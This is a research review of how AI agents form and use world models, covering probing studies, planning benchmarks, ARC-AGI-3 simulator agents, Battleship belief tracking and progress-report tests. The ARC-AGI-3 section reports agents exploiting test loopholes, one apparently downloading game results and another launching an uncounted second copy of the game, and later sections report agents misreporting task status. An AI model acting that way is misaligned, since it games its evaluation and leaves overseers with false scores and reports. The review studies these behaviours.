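An agent with a world model has to predict what its actions will do, as well as track the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such predictions in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned by trial and error over 250 million moves and had no separate world model.

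Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, it would represent, for each square, the direction from which it would next step there and the direction in which it would next push a box away. Linear probes recovered both directions from the agent's activations far better than similar probes did from the visible board. The recovered directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that was blocked.

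When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves before starting, its internal routes predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at about the same stage as the routes appeared.

They also tested whether the routes controlled the agent's behaviour. In 200 specially built puzzles they altered the activations to make the agent walk the longer of two paths, and in another 200 to make it push a box the longer way round. At the last of the network's three layers, this worked 98.8 per cent of the time for walking and 80.6 per cent for pushing. Alterations of similar size based on random probes worked 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time. The pushing result was much less convincing at the first layer, where the alterations worked 56 per cent of the time and those based on random probes worked 32 per cent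 of the time.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to plan without anyone giving it an explicit model. It also goes further than the theorems on recovering a model from a policy, which don't show that an agent uses the model. Bush and colleagues report that agents of this design outperform MuZero, which plans with a separate learned model, at Sokoban. But the agent's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which suits the game, and the experimenters knew which concepts to look for. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

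### Whether directions fit one map

Researchers can also test a network by looking at its outputs. The obvious check, whether each output is legal, can be very weak. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

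Their alternative uses a result from the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations, and any two different states must differ in at least one continuation, which may be many steps long. This gives two tests:

- In the compression test, the network receives two histories that lead to the same state. It passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
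- In the distinction test, the two histories lead to different states. Recall is the share of the shortest continuations that separate those states which the network also accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan. They computed routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions and an end marker. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random wandering. On new trips, the networks produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of the first network's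 routes were the shortest possible.

The table gives percentages. The last two columns show how many routes remained valid when the experimenters sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely. Every replacement left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid with detours at 1% of turns | Valid with detours at 10% of turns |
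|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 66 | 6 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 64 | 4 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first two networks nearly always treated two ways of reaching the same intersection as if they led to different places, though the probe and the legality test would both have suggested that they had learned the map. Their performance also fell quickly when detours were introduced. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of 40-turn trips contain at least one. If the routes were about that long, a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail.

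Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the third network's directions. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

Training on random routes helped more than training on efficient ones, probably because it exposed the network to more ways of reaching each place. The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games scored well on both tests and handled forced moves, while the one trained on championship games scored badly and failed immediately. Agents trained mainly on examples of work that went smoothly may have the same weakness, though nobody has shown this.

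*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21 per cent on compression and 56 per cent on distinction. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures mainly show that a model can answer correctly without making consistent judgments.

Later work suggests that part of the taxi result came from the network's shape and the choice of trips. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with 48 narrow layers did substantially better than networks with 12 wide ones. The paper also avoids test trips that need longer planning than the training trips, because a network that can't find a route may give impossible directions even if its map is sound. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction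 and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the test to look for broken connections that next-step tests miss.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network may also have learned a coherent model that is the wrong one for a new task. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of planetary positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in positions in systems outside its training data.

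Both Newton's laws and a rule that merely continues the curve of an orbit can produce such predictions. To find out which the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. A network that already represented masses and distances as Newton's law requires should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When a program searched for the formula that best described the predictions, it found a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

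In a smaller experiment, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the values were forces, and the experiment covered only five solar systems, so the results are weak evidence about what these models have learned about gravity.

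Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the original design. The first network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so before training, neighbouring positions were no more alike than distant ones. Its internal map of space was still distorted after training. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, the network learned something like Kepler's geometry, and linear probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less well. With only two, it learned something like Newton's law, and the probes recovered the force almost perfectly but the ellipse less well.

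This reply weakens the claim that such networks can't learn physical laws, but it relies on probes, which have the limits described above. It also required people who already knew that two positions are enough for Newton's law. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately but was less useful for calculating forces, so training for accurate prediction alone would favour it.

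In a similar case, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct Othello boards. Many of the reconstructed boards were wrong but had exactly the right set of legal next moves, so the networks had learned enough of the board for the original task. A folder agent might likewise distinguish states of the drive based on which commands will run, and treat a used and an unused Dogwood as the same because both can be deleted.

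### Planning problems and the claim that language models cannot plan

A planning test gives a model a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions, and the model must produce a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A program can then check every step. PlanBench is a collection of such problems, including Blocksworld, in which the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but replaces the meaningful names with unrelated words.

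Renaming the actions in a problem tests whether a model solves it from the stated rules or from what it has read about those actions. Suppose the folder problem calls copying "frell" and deleting "vask", and states that nobody may vask a folder before frelling it. A conventional planning program would solve this version just as easily, because the logic is unchanged, but a model that relies on having read about copying and deleting files would do worse.

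The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati claimed that language models cannot plan. He had good grounds, because earlier models did worse when the names in a planning task were obscured. Fairly recent models still show this effect. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with ordinary names and none with obscured ones.

Newer models have overturned the general claim. The same paper tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight types of problem from a 2023 planning competition. On two of those types, both with repetitive plans, all three models matched or beat every conventional planner in the comparison. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of PlanBench problems, two of them with disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved about 97 per cent on average.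 Its results varied little between the sets, so the renaming can't have mattered much.

However, GPT-5 mini averaged 77 per cent on the same problems, and its scores varied widely from one set to another. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than when the paper's system had it translate the problem into a formal planning language. A narrower version of Kambhampati's claim therefore still holds: a language model's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct, so a person or program should check them.

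These tests also provide limited evidence about implicit world models, because the prompts in the competition problems include a formal file listing what each action requires and changes. An explicit action model contains the same information. Solving a renamed problem therefore shows that a model can reason with a written world model, but not that it already had one. This supports both sides of the dispute, since the planning ability comes from training and the facts about the world come from the file.

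### Predicting what an action will do

Researchers can instead ask a language model what will happen after an action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that make such predictions for websites, terminals, tools and conversations. It reports that in text games simulating household tasks and simple science experiments, these models predict the complete next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time. The models had trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs in each environment, so the figure doesn't show how well a model without that training would predict in a new environment.

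Web pages are harder to predict, because a page can take up thousands of tokens while a click changes only a few items. Many systems therefore predict a short description of the change instead of the whole new page. One study in the survey found that these descriptions worked about as well as full pages for choosing the next action, but deteriorated fastest as the model predicted further ahead. Predictions are also hard to score, because several descriptions of the next page may be equally correct.

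Small errors matter more over many steps. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, and an error is never corrected, the whole prediction is correct 90 per cent of the time after ten steps, 61 per cent after 50 and 37 per cent after 100. Errors also grew in the orbit network, which works in a continuous setting. Its average squared error was about 2,000 times larger at 100 steps than at one, although still far smaller than the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a network trained only on exact positions soon predicted that planets would fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Adding random noise to the training positions made the network much more robust, so how fast errors grow depends partly on training.

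Replanning after each observation avoids most of this growth, but it can't undo an irreversible first action. High average accuracy can also hide errors on rare events, as with the error limits in the theorems. If one deletion in 100 breaks something, a model that always predicts "nothing will break" is still right 99 per cent of the time.

### From test worlds to a working agent

In most of these experiments, the experimenters already knew the correct answers, such as the rules of Othello, the streets of Manhattan and the law of gravity. The tests by Vafa and colleagues can't run without a candidate model to compare with the network. On a company's shared drive, an administrator could test whether the folder agent correctly predicts the effects of copying and deleting, but could not check it against dependencies that no one has recorded.

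The test problems also usually contain everything needed to solve them. An Othello transcript determines the board, and a planning file lists the whole starting state. The folder agent, however, has to discover that the invoice script reads Dogwood, and a high score on a fully described problem doesn't show that the agent will look for facts it hasn't been given.

These tests also do not show that an agent will apply what it knows in the middle of a task. The illegal chess moves in *AutoHarness* illustrate that it may not. Most of the tests leave out the long context, competing instructions and waiting user that an agent has to deal with at work.

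The taxi experiment includes a simple form of stopping. The end marker was legal only at the destination, so a network had to keep track of its position to produce the marker at the right time. On ordinary trips, all three networks nearly always did this. But the prompt gave the destination, and the whole task was to arrive there, whereas the folder agent's instruction doesn't specify which folders count as old.

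## Experiments that give agents an explicit world model

Few researchers have tested the same agent with and without a written world model. Others have compared different forms of written world model, or compared a language model alone with a program that already contains the task's rules. The results range from large gains to clear losses, and more elaborate world models did not reliably perform better. Results depended more on whether the world model was accurate when the agent chose an action, and on how the agent used it.

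### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that test whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid and chooses from a set of actions. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and an agent that fails a level can reset it and try again.

The benchmark compares the number of actions the agent took on each completed level with the number people took when they played the game for the first time. It combines these results into a score of up to 100 for each game, then averages the scores across games. Exploratory moves and resets count as actions, but thinking and running programs do not. An agent that can predict the result of a move without making it therefore has an advantage, so these games should suit explicit world models well.

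In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent in which OpenAI's Codex wrote a Python program that simulated the game, checked the program against everything it had seen so far, simplified it, and used it to plan. Another tool carried out each plan one move at a time and stopped as soon as the real grid differed from the predicted one. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the agent averaged 58.12 over the 25 public games and finished 15 of them. With GPT-5.4, it averaged 41.29 and finished eight.

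Early versions of the test had loopholes, and agents with fewer constraints on their behaviour were more likely to use them. One agent appears to have downloaded a record of the game's results or similar material from the web. Another appears to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves that didn't count. The copy would have worked as a perfect world model that the agent didn't have to write. Rodionov closed the loopholes and discarded the affected results.

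### Four versions of one agent

The agent combined so many mechanisms that its scores couldn't show which of them mattered. Rodionov separated them in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), which compares four versions of a simpler agent. They differ only in their prompts and in the files they start with:

- The textual version keeps a short written description of the game, which covers what the agent predicts, why it believes this, what the objective seems to be and which observations it can't yet explain.
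- The program version keeps the same description and also maintains a program that simulates the game and plans moves. The agent decides how to organise the code.
- The simplification version is the program version with extra prompts between turns of play, which ask the agent to replace special cases with general rules.
- The replay version adds a fixed structure for the program, templates to fill in, and tools that test the program against the record of play.

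The main replay tool feeds every recorded action into the agent's program, starting from level 1, and compares the program's output with what happened in the game. Every cell of every grid has to match once any animation has settled. A mismatch is firm evidence that the program is wrong, but a match shows only that it fits the moves so far. If the folder agent had such a tool, replaying its past commands could confirm that its program predicts copying and deleting correctly. But the program would pass even if it left out the invoice script, because nothing in the record involves the script.

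All four versions could run code, so the textual one could write throwaway scripts for calculations. A separate controller ended a run after 1,500 actions on one level, or when the agent returned twice in a row without making a move. These limits were the same for all four versions, so the comparison doesn't test halting criteria.

Rodionov ran each version with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and the more intensive "xhigh". Each of the 16 combinations played each of the 25 public games once, and carried nothing over from one game to the next. These are the average scores:

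| Model and effort | Textual | Program | Simplification | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

A better language model or more reasoning effort improved every version, often by more than any change in the form of the world model. Requiring a program raised the score in only one of four rows. With GPT-5.5 it lowered the score at both levels of effort, and Rodionov suggests that building the simulator took effort away from solving the game. The simplification prompts raised the program version's score in three rows but lowered it with GPT-5.4 at high effort. Repeatedly reorganising a half-correct world model may hurt an agent that doesn't yet understand the game.

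The replay version came first in every row, but its 2.27-point lead over the textual version in the bottom row is weak evidence that it is better. Scores varied so much from game to game that the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points. In Rodionov's results for individual games, the replay version did better on ten games, worse on ten and equally well on five. In one game it got stuck on a wrong idea and scored 4.76, while the textual version scored 90.56. That game alone cut the replay version's average lead by more than three points.

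The consistent ranking is better evidence. If all four versions were equally good, the same version would come first in all four rows by luck only about one time in 64. So the replay version probably has some advantage, though we can't tell from these results how large it is.

### The cost of maintaining the model

Rodionov measured cost in weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as one, each new token it reads as a sixth, and each token it rereads from a cache as a sixtieth. The weights follow OpenAI's relative prices for the two models.

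In the bottom row of the table, the textual version used about 68 million weighted tokens over the 25 games, and the program version used 74 million. Simplification raised the total to 163 million, and replay raised it to 222 million. Most of the extra tokens therefore went to repeatedly revising and testing the simulator rather than writing it. Across the four settings, the replay version used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many weighted tokens as the textual one.

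Raising the reasoning effort improved the result more than switching to the replay version did, and it used far fewer additional tokens. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, switching from the textual version to the replay version added 6.8 points and 142 million weighted tokens. Keeping the textual version and raising the effort to xhigh added 13.7 points and 5 million weighted tokens.

However, an agent that uses fewer tokens isn't always more efficient. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares different runtimes and models, warns that an agent may use few tokens because it gave up too early, or many because it kept repeating actions that failed. In Rodionov's tests with GPT-5.5 at high effort, the program version used the fewest tokens and scored lowest.

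The games also leave out the work of keeping a model up to date. Their rules never change, so a correct program stays correct, and the agent has to revise its program only when new evidence contradicts it. A model of a shared drive can become outdated, for instance when someone writes a new script that reads Alder. The agent would have to keep checking for such changes, because replaying old commands would not reveal them.

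### The same games with a stronger model

Rodionov later ran the textual and replay versions with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at xhigh effort and at a higher setting called max. People took 17,135 actions in total on the 183 levels of the public games.

| Version and effort | Score | Levels unfinished | Actions | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | not reported | 32 million |
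| Replay, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
| Replay, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

At maximum effort, the textual version finished every level with 41 per cent fewer actions than people needed. Rodionov concludes that, with this model, an agent can finish these games efficiently without having to maintain a simulator, simplify it or replay its history.

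The replay version still used fewer actions. At max effort it saved 2,353, using about 31,000 extra weighted tokens for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an action can do. It would not be for an agent whose moves are free and easy to undo, but it might be for the folder agent if one of the avoided actions was a deletion.

Both versions had changed since the main experiment, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the new model. In one change, when an agent failed a level after more than 50 further actions, the controller prompted it to look for evidence it had missed and try a different plan. An intermediate replay version with this prompt and a faster connection to the game scored 82.01 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, up from 74.78. Rodionov didn't test the two changes separately, but the gain is larger than the gap between any two versions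 in the bottom row of the main table.

### What the comparison leaves out

Each version played each game only once in each setting, so it is unknown how much scores would vary between runs. The games are also public and came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so either model might have been trained on material about them. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its grids. The benchmark's designers treat the public games as an easier demonstration set and keep others private to measure how well agents generalise.

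The design also lacks a version with replay but without simplification, so it can't show whether the replay version needed the simplification prompts or would have done better without them when the model was weak. The design can't separate the value of the replay tools from that of the fixed code structure and templates that came with them. The controller didn't force the agent to run the tools, so the comparison measures the effect of supplying them and asking the agent to use them.

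The study's most serious limitation as a test of whether agents need an explicit world model is that its baseline, the textual version, also has one. That version's prompt makes it the agent's primary objective to "build and maintain a world model of the game" and requires the agent to keep that model in a file. The study did not test any version without a written model. It is therefore good evidence that a strong agent can manage with a world model written in prose instead of as a program, but not that an agent can rely on what is in its weights.

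### Keeping track of what is unknown

A prose description can mention an unexplained observation, but it usually doesn't give the probability of each possible explanation. Records that include these probabilities are easy to test in the game of Battleship, because the hidden state is just the layout of the ships.

Jung and Son (2026), in *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, gave agents 40 shots to sink ships covering 14 squares of an 8 × 8 board. The agents could also ask up to 15 questions about where the ships were, and their observations contained 10 per cent noise. A program maintained a belief state in the form of 500 sample layouts, which it updated after each observation. Jung and Son added further layers to this program one at a time and played 54 games with each, three on each of 18 boards. They also tested language models that played without the program:

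| Agent | Turns that call a language model | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state only | 0% | 50.0% |
| Belief state and planning | 0% | 74.1% |
| The same, with self-revision by fixed rules | 0% | 55.6% |
| The same, with self-revision by a small language model | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 100% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 100% | 77.8% |

The agent with only a belief state always shot at the square most likely to contain a ship and never asked a question. The planning agent previewed each possible shot or question and chose based on how much the result should narrow down the possible layouts. Both had the same information about the uncertainty, but only the planning agent used it to decide what to find out. Similarly, the column of open questions in the folder table has little value unless something makes the agent look for the answers.

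The confidence intervals that Jung and Son report for the two win rates overlap (37.1 to 62.9 per cent and 61.1 to 83.9 per cent), although their paper says they don't and uses this to support the gain from planning. The gain is still probably real. If planning made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in only about one in 100 experiments, or somewhat more often because the agents played each board three times.

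The agents with self-revision could change their own strategy when their predictions had been poor for several turns. They won fewer games than the planning agent, but Jung and Son had also changed the rule for asking questions, so these agents asked only eight or nine per game instead of about 12. When the question rule stayed the same, turning rule-based revision on or off made almost no difference overall. Revision helped on boards where the belief state stayed inaccurate for a long time. On other boards, it reacted to a brief loss of confidence that would have passed, and diverted shots from an area where the agent was already aiming well.

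Without any of this structure, GPT-5 mini played about as well as the planning program. A capable model can evidently replace a hand-built belief tracker in a game this small, though it requires a model call on every turn. The study didn't test whether GPT-5 mini would improve if given the belief state, which would be the most useful comparison. The closest evidence comes from earlier work by Grand and colleagues, which Jung and Son cite. In that work, Llama-4-Scout with a full set of Bayesian tools scored 0.764 on a 0-to-1 measure of targeting accuracy. The same model on its own scored 0.353 in Jung and Son's tests. The boards were different, so the true gain may be smaller or larger.

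### Decisions based on a current record

In *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, Sun (2026) tested a system in which a program stores the information needed for the next decision and chooses the action by a fixed rule. A language model still writes the questions and answers, and sometimes estimates whether the information is sufficient. Most of the tests used Granite 4 Micro, a small IBM model.

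In one test, the agent had to find one person among 200 from an incomplete description. It could ask for another detail, look at someone's full profile, or reject that person and try another. In the hardest scenario, a question reduced the candidates from 12 to five, and the agent then looked at a wrong one. This also ruled out other candidates who shared one of that person's attributes, which left three. A program that updated its list in this way found the right person every time. The language model succeeded in 35 per cent of runs when it chose its actions from the prompt, and adding the decision rule to the prompt made no difference. An agent that just kept trying candidates succeeded in 60 per cent.

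Sun attributes the failures to the model not having the shortened list when it made its choice. In two other scenarios, the model needed only the number of remaining candidates, which it could see, and with the rule in its prompt it succeeded 95 and 100 per cent of the time. Giving the model a maintained record might therefore have been enough, without moving the decision into code.

In another test, an agent had to schedule a meeting from a request that lacked up to four necessary details: the date, time, duration and list of people. It had six turns, and could use each to ask a question or create the event. The agent that worked from the prompt alone always succeeded when at most one detail was missing, but succeeded only 10 per cent of the time when all four were. It often created an event too early because it tended to treat phrases such as "Jack's usual slot" as usable times. The agent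 with the decision program succeeded in every run, because it didn't create an event until its check showed that all four details were present in usable form.

The separate program also made one failure easy to repair. In runs with one detail missing, the agent succeeded only 75 per cent of the time with another small model, Llama 3 8B. In the logs, the agent correctly identified the missing duration and decided to ask, but then asked for the start time, which it already had. Sun restricted the questions to details marked as missing, and the success rate rose to 100 per cent. This is a small example of the easier repairs that supporters of explicit structure expect.

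In the third test, the agent had a question and a few retrieved passages, and had to decide whether to stop searching or fetch more passages, which it could do up to twice. For 50 of the questions, the passage with the answer was missing at first but would appear within those two rounds. Deciding from the prompt, the model had the answer when it stopped on only 14 per cent of these questions. The figure was 88 per cent when the same model instead estimated the probability that the passages were sufficient, and a program compared the estimate with a threshold. (These figures are from Sun's results table, and the text gives both as two points lower.) In 64 per cent of its failures on these questions, the model deciding from the prompt wrote that the answer was missing but chose to stop anyway.

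The program's advantage came mostly from continuing when the model alone would have stopped. The questions were built so that an agent that always fetched passages twice would have found the answers to all 50 of these, and to the 50 easy ones whose answers were there from the start. The estimate helped by avoiding some unnecessary searches, but the agent that used it still averaged 0.62 extra searches on the easy questions, compared with 0.10 for the agent working from the prompt. If a search takes almost no time or compute, a fixed number of searches is the better rule.

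Sun expects stronger models to narrow some of these gaps. All three tests also used tasks where the experimenter could list in advance everything that might be missing and every action the agent could take.

### Agents that seldom used a perfect simulator

In these tests, the program consulted its record automatically. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead let the agent decide whether to consult a world model. The agent could try out an action in an exact copy of its environment before taking it. Because the copy was exact, its predictions were always right.

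Nine models that process both text and images attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, solving Sokoban puzzles, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, and moving objects with a robot arm. With the simulator available, two models did slightly better on average, one did equally well and six did worse. The table shows five of them:

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Runs in which the agent used it |
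|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |

Using the simulator more often didn't help. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every run and had the largest drop. When Qian and colleagues required all the models to simulate before acting, average success fell on every kind of task, and by more than when simulation was optional. Many agents got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without acting, or misread the simulated result. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than to compare several actions. GPT-4o helped classify these failures, so the categories are approximate.

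Part of the loss may come from the way the test counted steps. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, a simulated action uses one of a limited number of steps, just as a real action does. An agent that simulated every move first could therefore make only half as many real ones. Results with the simulator might have been better if simulated actions hadn't counted toward the limit.

GPT-5's success rate rose in the two games where a single mistake can be final, from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban. The published percentages are consistent with 64 runs of each game, which would mean only eight more successes on the lake and five more in Sokoban. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate on the lake fell by 16 percentage points. Still, GPT-5's gains fit the theory that looking ahead is most valuable when the agent can't undo a bad move.

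GPT-5 also improved on the lake without the simulator, from 77 to 82 per cent, when it had to write down a prediction before each move. The prediction could come only from the model's own implicit knowledge, and writing it down gave a little less than half the gain that a perfect simulator gave.

Prompting agents to use the simulator barely changed how often they did. The prompt raised GPT-4o's use on the robot-arm task from 12.9 to 13.7 per cent of runs, while GPT-5's use fell slightly. Training one small model on 531 successful examples made it use the simulator more and improved its results by a few points on the tasks it had practised, but its results on new tasks hardly improved. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents need training in when to simulate and what to do with the result. Models newer than the ones they tested may already do this better.

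### Giving the plan to a classical planner

Another way to make sure an agent uses its world model is to take planning away from the language model. In LLM+P, a system that Rodionov contrasts with his own, people supply a formal description of every action, with its preconditions and effects. The language model translates the starting state and the goal into the same formal language. A classical planner, a search program that uses no language model, then finds a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal.

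For the shared drive, the formal description could state that deleting an original requires a verified copy. The planner would then never delete Birch before copying it, however the user worded the request. In the earlier result, GPT-5.4 planned much better through a formal translation than alone, which suggests that this division of labour can still help fairly recent models.

The planner's guarantee covers only the problem as written. If the action description has no condition about other programs that use a folder, or if the language model records Dogwood as unused, the planner will produce a valid plan that deletes the price list. LLM+P also requires someone to know the actions' effects beforehand. It couldn't play an ARC-AGI-3 game from the start, because discovering what the actions do is most of the task. Rodionov's agents had to write the equivalent description themselves and correct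 it as they played.

### When structure helped and when it did harm

An explicit world model helped most when ordinary software updated it and used it in every decision, as in Sun's tests and the planning version of Battleship. It often did harm when the agent had to interpret a simulator's predictions itself, especially if the agent had to simulate before acting rather than choosing whether to. Rodionov's replay version falls between these cases, because the agent was instructed in its prompt to run the tests but not forced to. This version had a modest but consistent advantage. A developer who adds a world model should therefore decide what will read it and how its predictions will affect the next action.

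Added structure hurt performance when it used up something the agent needed for the task. In Rodionov's experiment, writing a simulator probably took up attention that GPT-5.5 needed for the task. In Battleship, the added structure used up turns and shots, and in the simulator study it may have used up some of the limited number of steps. Experimenters can easily miss such losses if they measure only whether the added component works.

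The evidence is mixed on whether better models make explicit structure unnecessary. The results from small models are consistent with this, since the largest gains came with Granite 4 Micro and GPT-5 mini played Battleship well without a belief tracker. Rodionov's figures fit it less well. The replay version closed about 8 per cent of the gap between the textual version's score and 100 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, but 87 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort and 69 per cent at max. These are single runs close to the top of the scale, so the exact percentages mean little, but they show no steady decline in the value of checking. *When Agents Fail* also reports that the best runtime varies with the model and the benchmark, so it is risky to apply a result from one pairing to another.

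The clearest gains also came from tasks where someone could list every unknown. A meeting request has four details, a person in Sun's test has five attributes, and the ships must be somewhere on 64 squares. A program can mark each item as known or unknown and keep asking until nothing is missing. The folder agent has no such list for Dogwood. It can record that it has searched the company's scripts and the finance department's spreadsheets, but it can't list every place a dependency might be, because nobody has told it how many there are.

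## Experiments on whether agents know when they are finished

An agent can reach its goal without recognising that it has, and most tests miss this because they score only the final state of the task. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored reaching the goal and recognising it separately for agents acting in simulated physical surroundings. Each agent had only its own camera view and received no signal about whether its actions had worked. It had to end the episode with a report, which a program checked against the hidden state of the world. One score counted the episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and the other also required a correct final report. Across 20 models and 1,000 episodes, models with similar results on the first score differed by up to 19.7 percentage points on the second. Of two models that reached the goal almost equally often, one reported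 its successes correctly, while the other kept acting after reaching the goal and did not end the episode.

Reporting the wrong status is also different from stopping at the wrong time. If the folder agent writes "not finished" after archiving the last folder, the error is harmless unless the runtime acts on the report. But when the agent ends its run with the Birch folder half copied, the copy is incomplete whatever the agent reports.

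### Progress reports on τ²-bench

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether models can report how far a task has got. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent solves problems for a simulated customer, such as a phone with slow mobile data. They left the tasks and tools alone and added one instruction. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO while the agent is still gathering information
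- READY when it is about to act but has changed nothing
- POST_OBS when it has changed something but the task isn't done
- COMPLETED when nothing remains to be done

A program determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and working out the stage from the resulting state. It did this before reading the model's tag, so that tag could not influence the result. The state doesn't show whether the agent has enough information to act, so the program accepted either of the first two tags until the state had changed.

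Eleven models attempted the full set of 114 telecom tasks. Seven of them included the tag in at least 93 per cent of the messages that required it, and the other four in 10 per cent or less. The table shows how often four generations of OpenAI models gave the correct tag:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
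| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for the last two models count tags that the strict scoring program rejected. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, so under strict scoring it got nothing right at any stage. A runtime using the same program would have had no usable reports from GPT-6 Astra, even though it was the most accurate model mid-task.

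The very low mid-task scores make the older models look more dangerous than they are. Among the five models that scored worst mid-task, 82 to 90 per cent of the well-formed wrong tags marked a stage the task had already passed, usually the one before anything had changed. A runtime that read such a tag would keep the run going, correctly, since the task was unfinished. Only the remaining 10 to 18 per cent marked the task as complete and could have ended a run too early.

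GPT-6 Astra's errors after completion would also have prolonged runs, because each time it named an earlier stage. Astra may have made some of these errors because it understood "completed" differently. It never gave that tag at the 18 checkpoints where it had handed the customer over to a human, or at 42 others where the customer hadn't yet written something like "thanks" or "it works". It was right at 65 of the remaining 75. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may read the tag as "issue resolved", but they found the customers' confirmations by keyword and don't conclude that caution caused the errors.

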